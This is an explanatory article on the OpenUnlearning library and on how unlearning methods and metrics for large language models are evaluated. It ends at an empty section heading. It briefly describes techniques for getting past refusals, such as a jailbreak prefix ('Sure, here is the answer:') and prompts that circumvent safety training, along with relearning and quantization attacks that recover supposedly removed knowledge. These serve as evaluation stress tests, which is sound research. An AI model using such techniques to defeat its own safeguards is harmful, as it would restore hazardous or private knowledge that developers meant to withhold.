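# OpenUnlearning: an open framework for testing unlearning in large language models

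## What is OpenUnlearning, and what problem was it built to solve?

OpenUnlearning is an open-source software library for testing machine unlearning in large language models. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses the influence of chosen data while keeping its other abilities. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Carnegie Mellon University and the company DatologyAI released the library in early 2025. It gives researchers one interface to three existing benchmarks, the main unlearning methods and 16 evaluation metrics, so they can try the same method on several benchmarks without rewriting it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the library, also reports a test of the metrics and a comparison of eight unlearning methods.

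Early work on unlearning mostly responded to privacy law, according to Ken Ziyu Liu's blog post *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", lets people ask a company to delete their data. Deleting someone's data from a database is simple, but a language model keeps no separate record of each person. Anything it has learned about someone is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

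Copyright is another motive for unlearning. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite lawsuits such as Tremblay v. OpenAI as a reason developers may need to remove books or articles from a finished model. Some researchers also want to remove dangerous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worry about models that help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Those prompts couldn't retrieve the knowledge if it had really been removed from the model.

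Developers could remove data from a model perfectly by retraining it from scratch without that data. For a large model, this costs far too much, and deletion requests keep coming. Lee and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks for deletion under the GDPR, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. Each request has a 30-day deadline, so the developer can't wait and retrain once for both. Researchers therefore look for cheaper approximations, most often a short extra round of training to remove the unwanted material.

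### One fictitious author

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors for *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), including Carmen Montenegro, a writer of historical fiction. Because these authors don't exist, no model could have learned about them from the web. Maini and colleagues then finetuned ordinary pretrained models, or trained them a little further, on 20 question-answer pairs about each author. Finetuning raised Llama-2-7B's score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. Unlearning starts from this finetuned model, which is called the *target model*.

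Suppose Montenegro asks to be forgotten. The 20 pairs about Montenegro, plus those about anyone else in the same request, form the *forget set*. The pairs about all the other authors form the *retain set*. Many methods train on the retain set during unlearning to limit damage to the model's other knowledge, and evaluators use it afterwards to measure that damage. Most of the OpenUnlearning experiments use TOFU's forget10 task, in which the forget set covers 20 authors and 400 pairs, and the retain set covers the other 180 authors.

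The last term is the *retain model*, which researchers make by finetuning the original pretrained model on the retain set only. This model can only guess what genre Montenegro writes in, so it might answer romance or, by chance, historical fiction. Unlearning should produce a model that behaves like the retain model, so the lowest possible score on the forget set is the wrong goal. A model that always avoids the words "historical fiction" behaves differently from the retain model, and somebody who can inspect its probabilities may be able to work out that Montenegro was once in the training data.

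Training a retain model for TOFU takes only a short finetuning run on a few thousand question-answer pairs. For a real person named in a pretraining corpus, it would mean repeating pretraining without that person's data, which is what unlearning is meant to avoid.

### The three benchmarks

TOFU has this control because its data is artificial. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the question-answer pairs, but their first attempt, with 50 fictitious authors, was too uniform. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used words like "tides" and "shadows". The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' jobs and other attributes in advance, and took title words from a list of real books. The finished benchmark has 4,000 pairs and three levels of difficulty, with 2, 10 or 20 authors to forget. It also includes questions about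 real authors and general world facts, to measure how much forgetting the fictitious authors damages what the model already knew.

MUSE uses real text. In its news version, the forget and retain sets are BBC articles from after August 2023. In its books version, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set comes from a fan wiki about it, because a model that has forgotten the novels should still be able to discuss them in general terms. MUSE also has much more text, with about 0.8 million tokens (word pieces) in the news forget set against 0.15 million for TOFU.

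Lee and colleagues also use more criteria than TOFU. They check whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. For developers, they add that the model should stay useful and that the method should handle large requests and successive ones. They tried eight unlearning methods and found only one that avoided severe privacy leakage.

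The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper that uses them, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote questions close to hazardous knowledge but left out the most sensitive material, since a public list of it would help attackers. Li and colleagues use the chemistry questions only to measure what models know, because they doubted that removing chemistry knowledge was worth the loss of general ability.

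The other big difference between WMDP and TOFU is where the knowledge came from. Li and colleagues used off-the-shelf chat models such as Zephyr-7B, which had picked up the hazardous material in ordinary training, rather than finetuning a model on it first. Their forget set is therefore an approximation, built from biology papers and GitHub passages on related topics, and the test questions are not used for unlearning. A retain model would require repeating pretraining, so they look instead for accuracy near 25%, the chance level with four options, along with steady scores on general tests. Success on WMDP is thus a different claim from success on TOFU, because WMDP compares the unlearned model with chance accuracy rather than with a model that never had the facts.

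### What was wrong before

Each of these benchmarks came with its own code, which made results hard to compare. Dorna and colleagues give several examples. NPO (negative preference optimization), a popular method that lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, had different formulations in the TOFU and MUSE code. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, was implemented only for WMDP. UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own outputs, was not implemented for any of the three. The metrics also differed between benchmarks. TOFU, for example, lacked MUSE's privacy tests.

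As a result, a reader who saw NPO do well on one benchmark and badly on another couldn't tell whether the data or the formula was responsible. Testing a new method on more than one benchmark took a lot of tedious work, and many researchers didn't do it. Much of that work was duplication. For instance, MUSE and WMDP both train on raw text, but each had its own code for preparing it.

### How the library works

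To add a component such as a method, dataset or metric to OpenUnlearning, a researcher writes a *handler*, a Python class or function that contains the logic, and registers it under a name. The researcher then writes a configuration file in YAML, a text format for settings, that gives the handler's name and parameters.

The handler for a new unlearning method is usually a modified version of the standard training class from Hugging Face, the most common toolkit for language models. Often the researcher needs to change only the function that computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The configuration file holds settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Keeping these settings separate from the code makes handlers reusable. For example, one dataset handler reads raw text and cuts it into chunks. A short configuration file points it at MUSE's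 news articles and sets a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and another file can point it at a different corpus with no new Python.

OpenUnlearning uses an open-source tool called Hydra to assemble the pieces of an experiment. Hydra reads a default experiment file, loads the configuration files named in it, and applies any changes the user types on the command line.

Suppose a user wants to make a model forget Montenegro, and Montenegro is one of the 20 authors in forget10. The user first runs a setup script that downloads saved evaluation results for the retain models. The user then runs a training command that specifies the TOFU experiment, the forget10 and retain90 splits, and a method, for example `trainer=GradDiff`. The program loads a target model that has learned all 200 authors and feeds it forget-set and retain-set examples together. GradDiff trains in reverse on the forget set, so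 the correct answer about Montenegro's genre becomes less likely with each step. It trains normally on the retain set to preserve what the model knows about the other authors. The result is the unlearned model. To try NPO on the same task, the user changes one word in the command and, ideally, tunes the settings again.

A second command evaluates the unlearned model. It needs the model's location and the saved results of the matching retain model, because some metrics compare the two. The user can also stress-test the model, such as by storing its weights at lower precision or briefly training it on the forget set again, to see whether the answer about Montenegro returns.

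Dorna and colleagues point out a limit to sharing metrics across benchmarks. MUSE's knowledge questions tend to have very short answers, so word overlap is a fair measure of whether the model got them right. TOFU's answers are whole sentences, so a model that answers "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance" will score well even though the genre, the one fact being tested, is wrong.

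### Repairs to the old benchmarks

Dorna and colleagues also changed the benchmarks, especially TOFU. Its original evaluation reused the training questions, which can inflate scores by rewarding memory for exact wording, so they use paraphrased questions in their experiments. TOFU also lacked text that was similar to its training data but that the model had never seen. Membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data, need such text. The researchers therefore generated new holdout data with the same GPT-4 version and prompts as the original data.

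Users had run into poor quality and text-processing problems with TOFU's original Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 models, so the OpenUnlearning team finetuned newer Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The project offered 16 finetuned models in June 2025, according to a copy of its README (the project's front page) preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Each of the four model types, which include a re-created Llama-2, has one version trained on all the authors in TOFU's dataset and three that skipped 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Researchers can therefore download both the starting model and the reference model for each of TOFU's three tasks. However, scores on the newer models don't match those in the 2024 TOFU paper.

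Other repairs make the runs faster. OpenUnlearning evaluates examples in batches, whereas the old MUSE code evaluated them one at a time. It also pads texts only to the length of the longest one in each batch, whereas TOFU padded every text to 512 tokens. With the 1B model, an experiment takes about 15 minutes and 20 GB of graphics memory, so a small academic group can run one. The team has also published more than 450 model checkpoints, so other researchers can test a new metric without first training hundreds of models.

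One file in the repository lists the results that the standard scripts produce with default settings, so users can confirm that they can reproduce the baselines. Tuned results go on a separate community leaderboard. This separation is sensible because a carefully tuned new method will often beat an untuned old one.

Dorna and colleagues standardized the implementations of these unlearning methods and ran them on their own models. They did not check whether the numbers in the original papers hold up, so a method's poor score in OpenUnlearning doesn't show that the paper introducing it reported its results incorrectly.

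### History and use

The library grew out of TOFU. According to the README, it replaced TOFU's code repository on February 27, 2025, though the paper dates the release to March. Three of TOFU's five authors, Pratyush Maini, Zachary Lipton and Zico Kolter, are among OpenUnlearning's seven authors. Vineeth Dorna and Anmol Mekala, who maintain the code, had earlier co-written AltPO, one of the methods in the library. OpenUnlearning therefore includes a benchmark and a method that members of its own team helped create. The code is public under the permissive MIT license, so anyone can check how it handles both.

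At first the library covered only TOFU and MUSE. RMU was added in March 2025, the membership inference attacks in April, and WMDP, UNDIAL and AltPO in May. Because the library kept growing, descriptions of it give different numbers of methods. The June 2025 preprint has nine. The README from the same month lists 11: it adds SatImp, WGA and CE-U and leaves out IdkNLL, which trains a model to answer "I don't know". The abstract that Dorna and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year gives 13, without naming them. Some additions came from outside the team, including more than five methods, according to the team's conference slides.

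The library seems to have kept growing in 2026. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), a paper from September, lists two further methods, LUNAR and BS-T, among the baselines it takes from the latest version. SourcePulse's *open-unlearning by locuslab*, an undated page that tracks activity on the project, lists 458 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. That count probably overstates interest in the library a little, because the team seems to have renamed the old TOFU repository and kept its stars. Ecosyste.ms records the same creation time, down to the second, for the old repository and the new one.

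Other researchers' use of OpenUnlearning is better evidence. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) builds its whole training and evaluation pipeline on the library and runs eleven methods through it. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) follows the library's procedure for choosing and scoring models on TOFU, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) takes its baseline methods from it. Others borrow less; *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), for example, uses the public retain models as a reference but ranks methods by its own score.

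Shared code hasn't removed every difference in setup, either. For MUSE, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* first finetunes the benchmark's released models on question-answer pairs. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), also from November, trains on chunks of raw text and uses question answering only for evaluation. Both papers cite OpenUnlearning as the precedent for their choice, so anyone comparing their MUSE scores still has to check how each team prepared its models.

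## Which measures of forgetting can be trusted?

A model can score well on an unlearning metric while the unwanted knowledge is still in its weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran unlearning methods on the MUSE benchmark and then quantized the resulting models, storing their weights at lower precision. Developers often do this to run a model on cheaper hardware. With methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

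Quantization adds no information about the forget set, so the knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues think it comes back because unlearning changes the weights so little. To avoid damaging the model, researchers use small learning rates, such as 0.00001 in MUSE, compared with 0.0003 for ordinary training of Llama 3 8B. Quantization then rounds each weight to the nearest of a few levels. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so after quantization the weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

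Anyone who tested only the full-precision models would have concluded that the unlearning had mostly worked. Dorna and colleagues therefore tested 12 of OpenUnlearning's metrics in a meta-evaluation.

### What the metrics measure

Suppose the correct answer to a question about Carmen Montenegro is "Carmen Montenegro writes novels in the genre of historical fiction". Tokens are often parts of words, but for simplicity we can count each of the ten words as one token.

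For *Exact Memorization*, the evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer up to each position, and checks whether the model's top prediction for the next token is right. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the answer has ten tokens and the model predicts "romantic" instead of "historical" but gets the other nine right, it scores 0.9.

*Extraction Strength* depends on how much of the answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If that takes k of the answer's T tokens, the score is:

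Extraction Strength = 1 − k/T

If the model needs "Carmen Montenegro writes novels" before it continues correctly, k is 4 and the score is 0.6. The model that predicts "romantic" needs nine of the ten words, so it scores 0.1. Extraction Strength therefore gives a model that has learned only the phrasing a much lower score than Exact Memorization does. It can also score a model too low. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that one wrong token late in the answer distorts the score. A model that ends the sentence with "historical novels" gets 0, even though the genre is right.

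*Probability* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. Familiar phrasing inflates this score too. If the model gives "historical" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other nine words 0.9, the score is still 0.72. *Paraphrased Probability* uses a reworded answer to reduce this effect.

*Truth Ratio* compares a reworded correct answer with a similar but false one:

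Truth Ratio = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(false))

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.06 and the false one 0.02, the ratio is 0.75. A model that gives both answers the same probability gets 0.5. The TOFU paper used a version designed for privacy, which Dorna and colleagues changed so that a higher value means more knowledge.

*ROUGE* measures the word overlap between the model's written answer and a reference answer. Paraphrased ROUGE uses a reworded reference. Jailbreak ROUGE starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" to get around a refusal.

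The last four metrics are membership inference attacks (MIAs), which differ in how they measure the model's confidence in a text. LOSS uses the average confidence over the whole text. ZLib adjusts this average for how easily the text compresses, because repetitive text is easier to predict. Min-K uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, and Min-K++ also accounts for how likely the alternative tokens were. Each attack's AUC-ROC measures how well it separates forget-set texts from unseen ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

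### The faithfulness test

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, had already compared five candidate metrics. They scored unlearned models, attacked them in four ways, including relearning and jailbreak prompts, and scored them again. They looked for metrics whose scores before and after an attack were strongly correlated, so that the models stayed in roughly the same order, and found that Extraction Strength did best.

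However, stable scores aren't necessarily correct. A metric that gave every model the same score would never change under attack, but it would be useless. Dorna and colleagues therefore added a test of *faithfulness*, which is how well a metric separates models that have the target knowledge from models that never had it.

OpenUnlearning trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Thirty learned the facts in forget10, the TOFU task with 20 authors to forget, from the original question-answer pairs, paraphrases of those pairs, or their biographies in the style of Wikipedia. The other 30 were never trained on the correct facts. Their training data was the retain set alone, the retain set plus wrong answers to the forget10 questions, or the retain set plus biographies of real celebrities. Each group of 30 covers every combination of three datasets, five learning rates and two checkpoints, saved after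 5 and 10 passes through the data.

The wrong answers and celebrity biographies make the test harder. A model trained on wrong answers about Montenegro has learned how such answers are phrased, so a metric that depends mostly on phrasing will give it too high a score.

Faithfulness is the AUC-ROC between the two groups, which is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. The researchers also chose the cutoff for each metric that best divided the groups, and counted a model as unlearned if it scored below the cutoff.

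### The robustness test

*Robustness* is how well a finding of successful unlearning still holds after later changes to the model. To measure it, Dorna and colleagues took about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods and tried to restore the unlearned knowledge.

For the relearning test, they finetuned each unlearned model on forget10 for one pass through the data. Any model learns something from this, so they trained the retain model in the same way and compared the two:

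relearning score = retain model's increase / unlearned model's increase, with a maximum of 1

If a metric rises by 0.2 for the retain model and by 0.4 for the unlearned one, the relearning score is 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much as a model seeing the facts for the first time, which suggests that it still had some of the knowledge and that its low score before relearning was misleading.

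For the other test, they quantized the models to 4 bits:

quantization score = metric before / metric after, with a maximum of 1

The paper prints this fraction inverted, but its text makes the intended direction clear. A metric that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after quantization scores 0.5, and one that falls scores 1. Dorna and colleagues used only models made with the lowest learning rate for this test, because quantization restores the most knowledge in them. They also tried reading answers from a middle layer of each model, but left this test out of the results because almost every metric got a perfect score.

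OpenUnlearning excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, since nobody would want to deploy them. For each metric, it also excluded the models that did not score as unlearned. This makes sense, because the test is whether a finding of successful unlearning holds up, but it means that the metrics are tested on different sets of models. A lenient metric lets in many half-unlearned models, whose knowledge may come back easily, while a strict one lets in only thoroughly unlearned models. For this reason, I would not read much into small differences in robustness between metrics.

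Dorna and colleagues argue that robust metrics are still needed even though these stress tests expose hidden knowledge, because the tests take extra computation and require access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have. They recommend the tests for a final audit before release and want metrics that need less computation for everyday work.

### Results for the 12 metrics

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
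|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| MIA: ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
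| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MIA: Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| MIA: LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| MIA: Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The combined scores are harmonic means, which are low if either component is low. For Extraction Strength, the robustness score is 2 × 0.95 × 0.68 / (0.95 + 0.68), or 0.79. The harmonic mean of that score and its faithfulness score of 0.92 is 0.85, which is its overall score.

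Extraction Strength ranked first, as it had in Wang and colleagues' work. But its relearning score was only 0.68. Many models with low Extraction Strength still regained the facts faster than the retain model learned them.

Truth Ratio was the best metric on the faithfulness test, which measures how well a metric separates the two groups of models, but it scored only 0.43 on relearning. Paraphrased Probability had an excellent relearning score but the worst faithfulness. Someone who ran only one of these tests could easily have picked the wrong metric.

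The MIAs are the clearest example of metrics that are faithful but not robust. Three of the four had a faithfulness of at least 0.92, yet LOSS and Min-K scored just 0.48 for robustness to quantization. This weakness matters for MUSE, which uses Min-K to measure privacy. Dorna and colleagues advise against relying on MIAs alone. A real developer may also lack the unseen text these attacks need and the retain model often used to calibrate them. In their conference slides, Dorna and colleagues call Extraction Strength the best metric overall but conclude that no metric is truly faithful or robust.

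### An objection to the formulas

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that the robustness formulas penalize changes in only one direction. Quantization can make a model write worse, for example, so ROUGE may fall even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The original formula gives ROUGE full marks for this. Their replacement penalizes a change either way:

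quantization score = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 now scores 0.89 instead of 1. The relearning formula changed similarly, so a metric also loses points if the unlearned model gains less than the retain model.

OpenUnlearning then tested 20 metrics on 150 new unlearned models from the same eight methods. Extraction Strength was still the best of the original 12, with an overall score of 0.875, ahead of Probability at 0.786. Truth Ratio dropped from 0.73 to 0.542 and Paraphrased ROUGE from 0.72 to 0.209.

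It's hard to say how much of this is due to the formulas, because Lee, Kim and Jo changed the formulas and the set of models at the same time. The new formulas penalize recovered knowledge less: a metric that doubles after quantization now gets 0.67 instead of 0.5. So a harsher penalty can't explain why Truth Ratio's relearning score fell from 0.43 to 0.234. Some models may have gained less than the retain model, which the old formula ignored, or the new set of models may have been harder for this metric. Extraction Strength's lead over the other 11 metrics held under both changes, which makes it the most dependable result here.

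### Looking inside the model

The same paper introduces the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which measures how much of the knowledge can still be recovered from inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. In *activation patching*, researchers copy a hidden state from one model into another and see how the output changes.

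UDS uses the target model, which still has all the facts, to read the hidden states of other models. It has two stages:

1. The researchers copy hidden states from the retain model into the target model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the key words, such as "historical fiction". The retain model never learned the fact, so the log-probability of the correct words drops. The size of the drop shows how much that layer normally contributes to the answer. Layers with a drop of 0.05 or less don't count.
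2. They repeat this with hidden states from the unlearned model. If the fact is gone, the drop should be as large as before. If it is still there, the target model can read it and the drop will be small.

The score for each layer is the drop in stage 2 divided by the drop in stage 1, kept between 0 and 1. UDS averages these scores, giving more weight to layers with a larger drop in stage 1. A result of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the model has no more of it than the retain model.

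One of their examples is a model unlearned with IdkDPO, which trains models to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The fact to forget was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the drop was 1.299 with the retain model's hidden state and 0.299 with the unlearned model's, so the layer scored 0.23. The overall score was 0.21, which means most of the knowledge was still recoverable. Logit lens, an older technique that converts each hidden state directly into word predictions, gave 0.80 for the same fact. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute this to unlearning having changed how the model represented the fact, so that the target model's later layers could still decode it but logit lens could not.

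UDS also gave sensible results on models with a known share of the knowledge. Versions of the 1B model that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. In the meta-evaluation, UDS had a faithfulness of 0.971, a robustness of 0.932 and an overall score of 0.951, the highest of the 20 metrics. It had an advantage over the original 12 metrics because it uses the retain model and the hidden states, but access to the inside of the model is not enough by itself. Logit lens had the same advantage and scored 0.902, while a measure of the similarity between two models' hidden states scored only 0.051.

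The biggest practical problem is the need for a retain model. Stage 2 can run without one and still ranks the 150 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the scores no longer have a fixed scale. They can show that one model has forgotten more than another, but not whether either has forgotten enough. Even the full version can't detect over-unlearning, because the score stops at 1. Lee, Kim and Jo ran their meta-evaluation only on TOFU, where the facts are short phrases, so they haven't shown that UDS works for long passages or for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

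### A different ranking for image-and-text models

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the meta-evaluation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. It tested 13 metrics, not including Extraction Strength, on MLLMU, a privacy benchmark with questions about people. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first with 0.950, followed by ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, with 0.921. Truth Ratio came third with 0.896, but it was now more robust (0.996) than faithful (0.814), the reverse of its earlier result.

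Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues calculate the quantization score from the amount of forgetting, whereas OpenUnlearning uses the amount of knowledge. If a knowledge score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, OpenUnlearning's formula gives 0.67. Measured as forgetting, the same change is a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, which gives 0.94.

Their models may also have had little knowledge to recover. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods, which uses the same forgetting task, the model scored only 0.242 on ROUGE-L for the forget set before unlearning, while the retain model, which never saw that data, scored 0.207. If the written answers were nearly as bad before unlearning as after it, relearning and quantization had little chance to make BLEU or ROUGE-L look unreliable. So I doubt that word overlap is the best measure for these models, but the results show that a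 ranking of metrics from TOFU may not carry over to another kind of model.

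## Which unlearning method does best, and why does the answer change?

OpenUnlearning compares eight unlearning methods. When the overall score includes privacy, SimNPO ranks first and GradDiff ranks last, but GradDiff ranks first if privacy is left out. The ranking changes partly because of what each method trains the model to do.

### The eight methods

All eight methods train on the forget set and the retain set together. In every method except RMU, the loss on the retain set is the ordinary training loss multiplied by a weight α, so the methods differ mainly in how they treat the forget set.

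GradDiff trains in reverse on it. If ℓ is the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, then:

GradDiff loss = −γ × ℓ(forget) + α × ℓ(retain)

The weight γ sets the strength of the forgetting term, which has no lower bound. Each drop in the probability of the correct answer reduces the loss further, so training keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

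NPO replaces the forgetting term with one that levels off:

NPO forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(p / p_target))

Here p is the model's current probability of giving the forget-set answer, p_target is that probability before unlearning, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. NPO pushes in the same direction as GradDiff but multiplies the push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is p / p_target. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely.

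SimNPO drops the comparison with the target model and divides by the answer's length, n tokens:

SimNPO forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) × log p − δ)

Suppose the target model gives each word of a ten-word answer about Carmen Montenegro a probability near 1, and unlearning has lowered each to 0.5. With β at 0.1, NPO still pushes these probabilities down at 67% of its initial strength. With β at 4.5 and the optional margin δ at 0, SimNPO does so at only 8%. OpenUnlearning's tuning included all these values, so SimNPO's push can weaken much earlier than NPO's.

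Other methods train the model to give a different answer. IdkNLL uses ordinary training on the forget-set questions, with "I don't know" as the answer, which can leave the original fact in place. When Lee, Kim and Jo tested one IdkNLL model with UDS, it scored 0.62 out of 1 on yes-or-no questions but 0.05 or less on every other type, so most of the facts were still in the model. They suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer but has no connection to a name or a book title.

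IdkDPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × log(p_new / p_new,target) − β × log(p_old / p_old,target))

The new answer is "I don't know" and the old one is the fact to forget. Dorna and colleagues print a minus sign before the first term as well, which would make "I don't know" less likely too. Lee, Kim and Jo give the correct form. AltPO has the same loss, but its new answer is a plausible alternative that the model wrote itself, such as a different genre for Montenegro. NPO is DPO without the term for the new answer, apart from a constant factor.

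RMU works on the model's hidden states at one chosen layer:

RMU loss = ‖h(forget) − c × u‖² + ‖h(retain) − h_target(retain)‖²

The first term moves every forget-set state h towards the same random point, given by a random vector u and a scale c. The second keeps the retain-set states where they were. RMU can damage knowledge closely related to what it removes. *Forget What Comes Next* taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then used RMU to remove the occupations of 256 of them. The removal succeeded, but accuracy on those 256 people's majors fell from 99% to 19%.

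UNDIAL takes the target model's own predictions, lowers the score of each correct forget-set token by a fixed amount, and trains the model to reproduce the adjusted predictions. This gives training a definite endpoint, which GradDiff lacks.

### Two rankings from the same models

Dorna and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU's forget10 task with Llama 3.2 1B. They gave each method 27 tuning trials, although the settings they list come to only 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO. They combined 10 metrics into three scores between 0 and 1.

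The *forgetting score* combines the four metrics that did best in the meta-evaluation: Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization, Truth Ratio and Paraphrased Probability. It is the harmonic mean of their values after each is subtracted from 1. The paper calls this a memorization score, which is confusing because a higher score means the model remembers less.

The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retain model on the four MIAs from the meta-evaluation. Dorna and colleagues don't give the formula, but Lee, Kim and Jo use this one for each attack:

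privacy score = 1 − |AUC − AUC_retain| / AUC_retain, with a minimum of 0

If an attack has an AUC of 0.5 on the retain model and 0.75 on the unlearned model, the score is 0.5. An AUC of 0.25 on the unlearned model gives the same score, because a difference in either direction counts against the model.

The utility score combines TOFU's general measure of usefulness with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. It is relative to the target model's result. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three scores.

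| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
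| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Target model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SimNPO's overall score is 3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00), or 0.53. GradDiff's is 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79), or about 0.01, because its privacy score is only 0.003. Leaving out privacy raises GradDiff's score to 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79), or 0.87, and drops SimNPO to sixth.

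The table's last figure for the retain model is 0.47, but Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 in both rankings. Their figure includes privacy, while 0.47 is the harmonic mean of the forgetting and utility scores alone, 2 / (1/0.31 + 1/0.99). On this measure, six of the eight methods score higher than the retain model, which they are supposed to imitate.

### Over-unlearning

The retain model's forgetting score is only 0.31 because it has learned how TOFU's answers about the other 180 authors are phrased. It can therefore predict many of the words in an answer about Montenegro without having been trained on any facts about her. GradDiff's score of 0.97 means its model can no longer predict even those easy words. This is over-unlearning, which means suppressing the forget set so strongly that the model behaves differently from one that was never trained on it.

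This is a privacy problem because an attacker can look for texts on which the model has unusually low confidence. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO probably have the same problem. Their forgetting scores are well above the retain model's, and their privacy scores of 0.06 are worse than the target model's 0.10 before unlearning.

IdkNLL has a poor privacy score for the opposite reason, since it barely forgot anything. Its overall score is almost identical to those of AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO, so this score can't distinguish a model that forgot too little from one that forgot too much.

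Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, showed how an attacker could exploit over-unlearning. They turned 84 forget10 questions into multiple-choice questions and checked which option an NPO model gave the lowest probability. When that probability was very low, the option was often the correct answer, even though the researchers had reworded it. An attacker could therefore recover the fact by choosing the least likely option.

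NPO also lowered the probability of some words in unrelated text. In Wikipedia passages, words that also appear in the forget set were on average 0.12 less probable under the NPO model than under a model trained only on the retain set. For some words, the probability fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A model that has to forget that someone is a carpenter should still be able to use the word "carpenter" elsewhere.

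### Tuning for one goal and ranking by another

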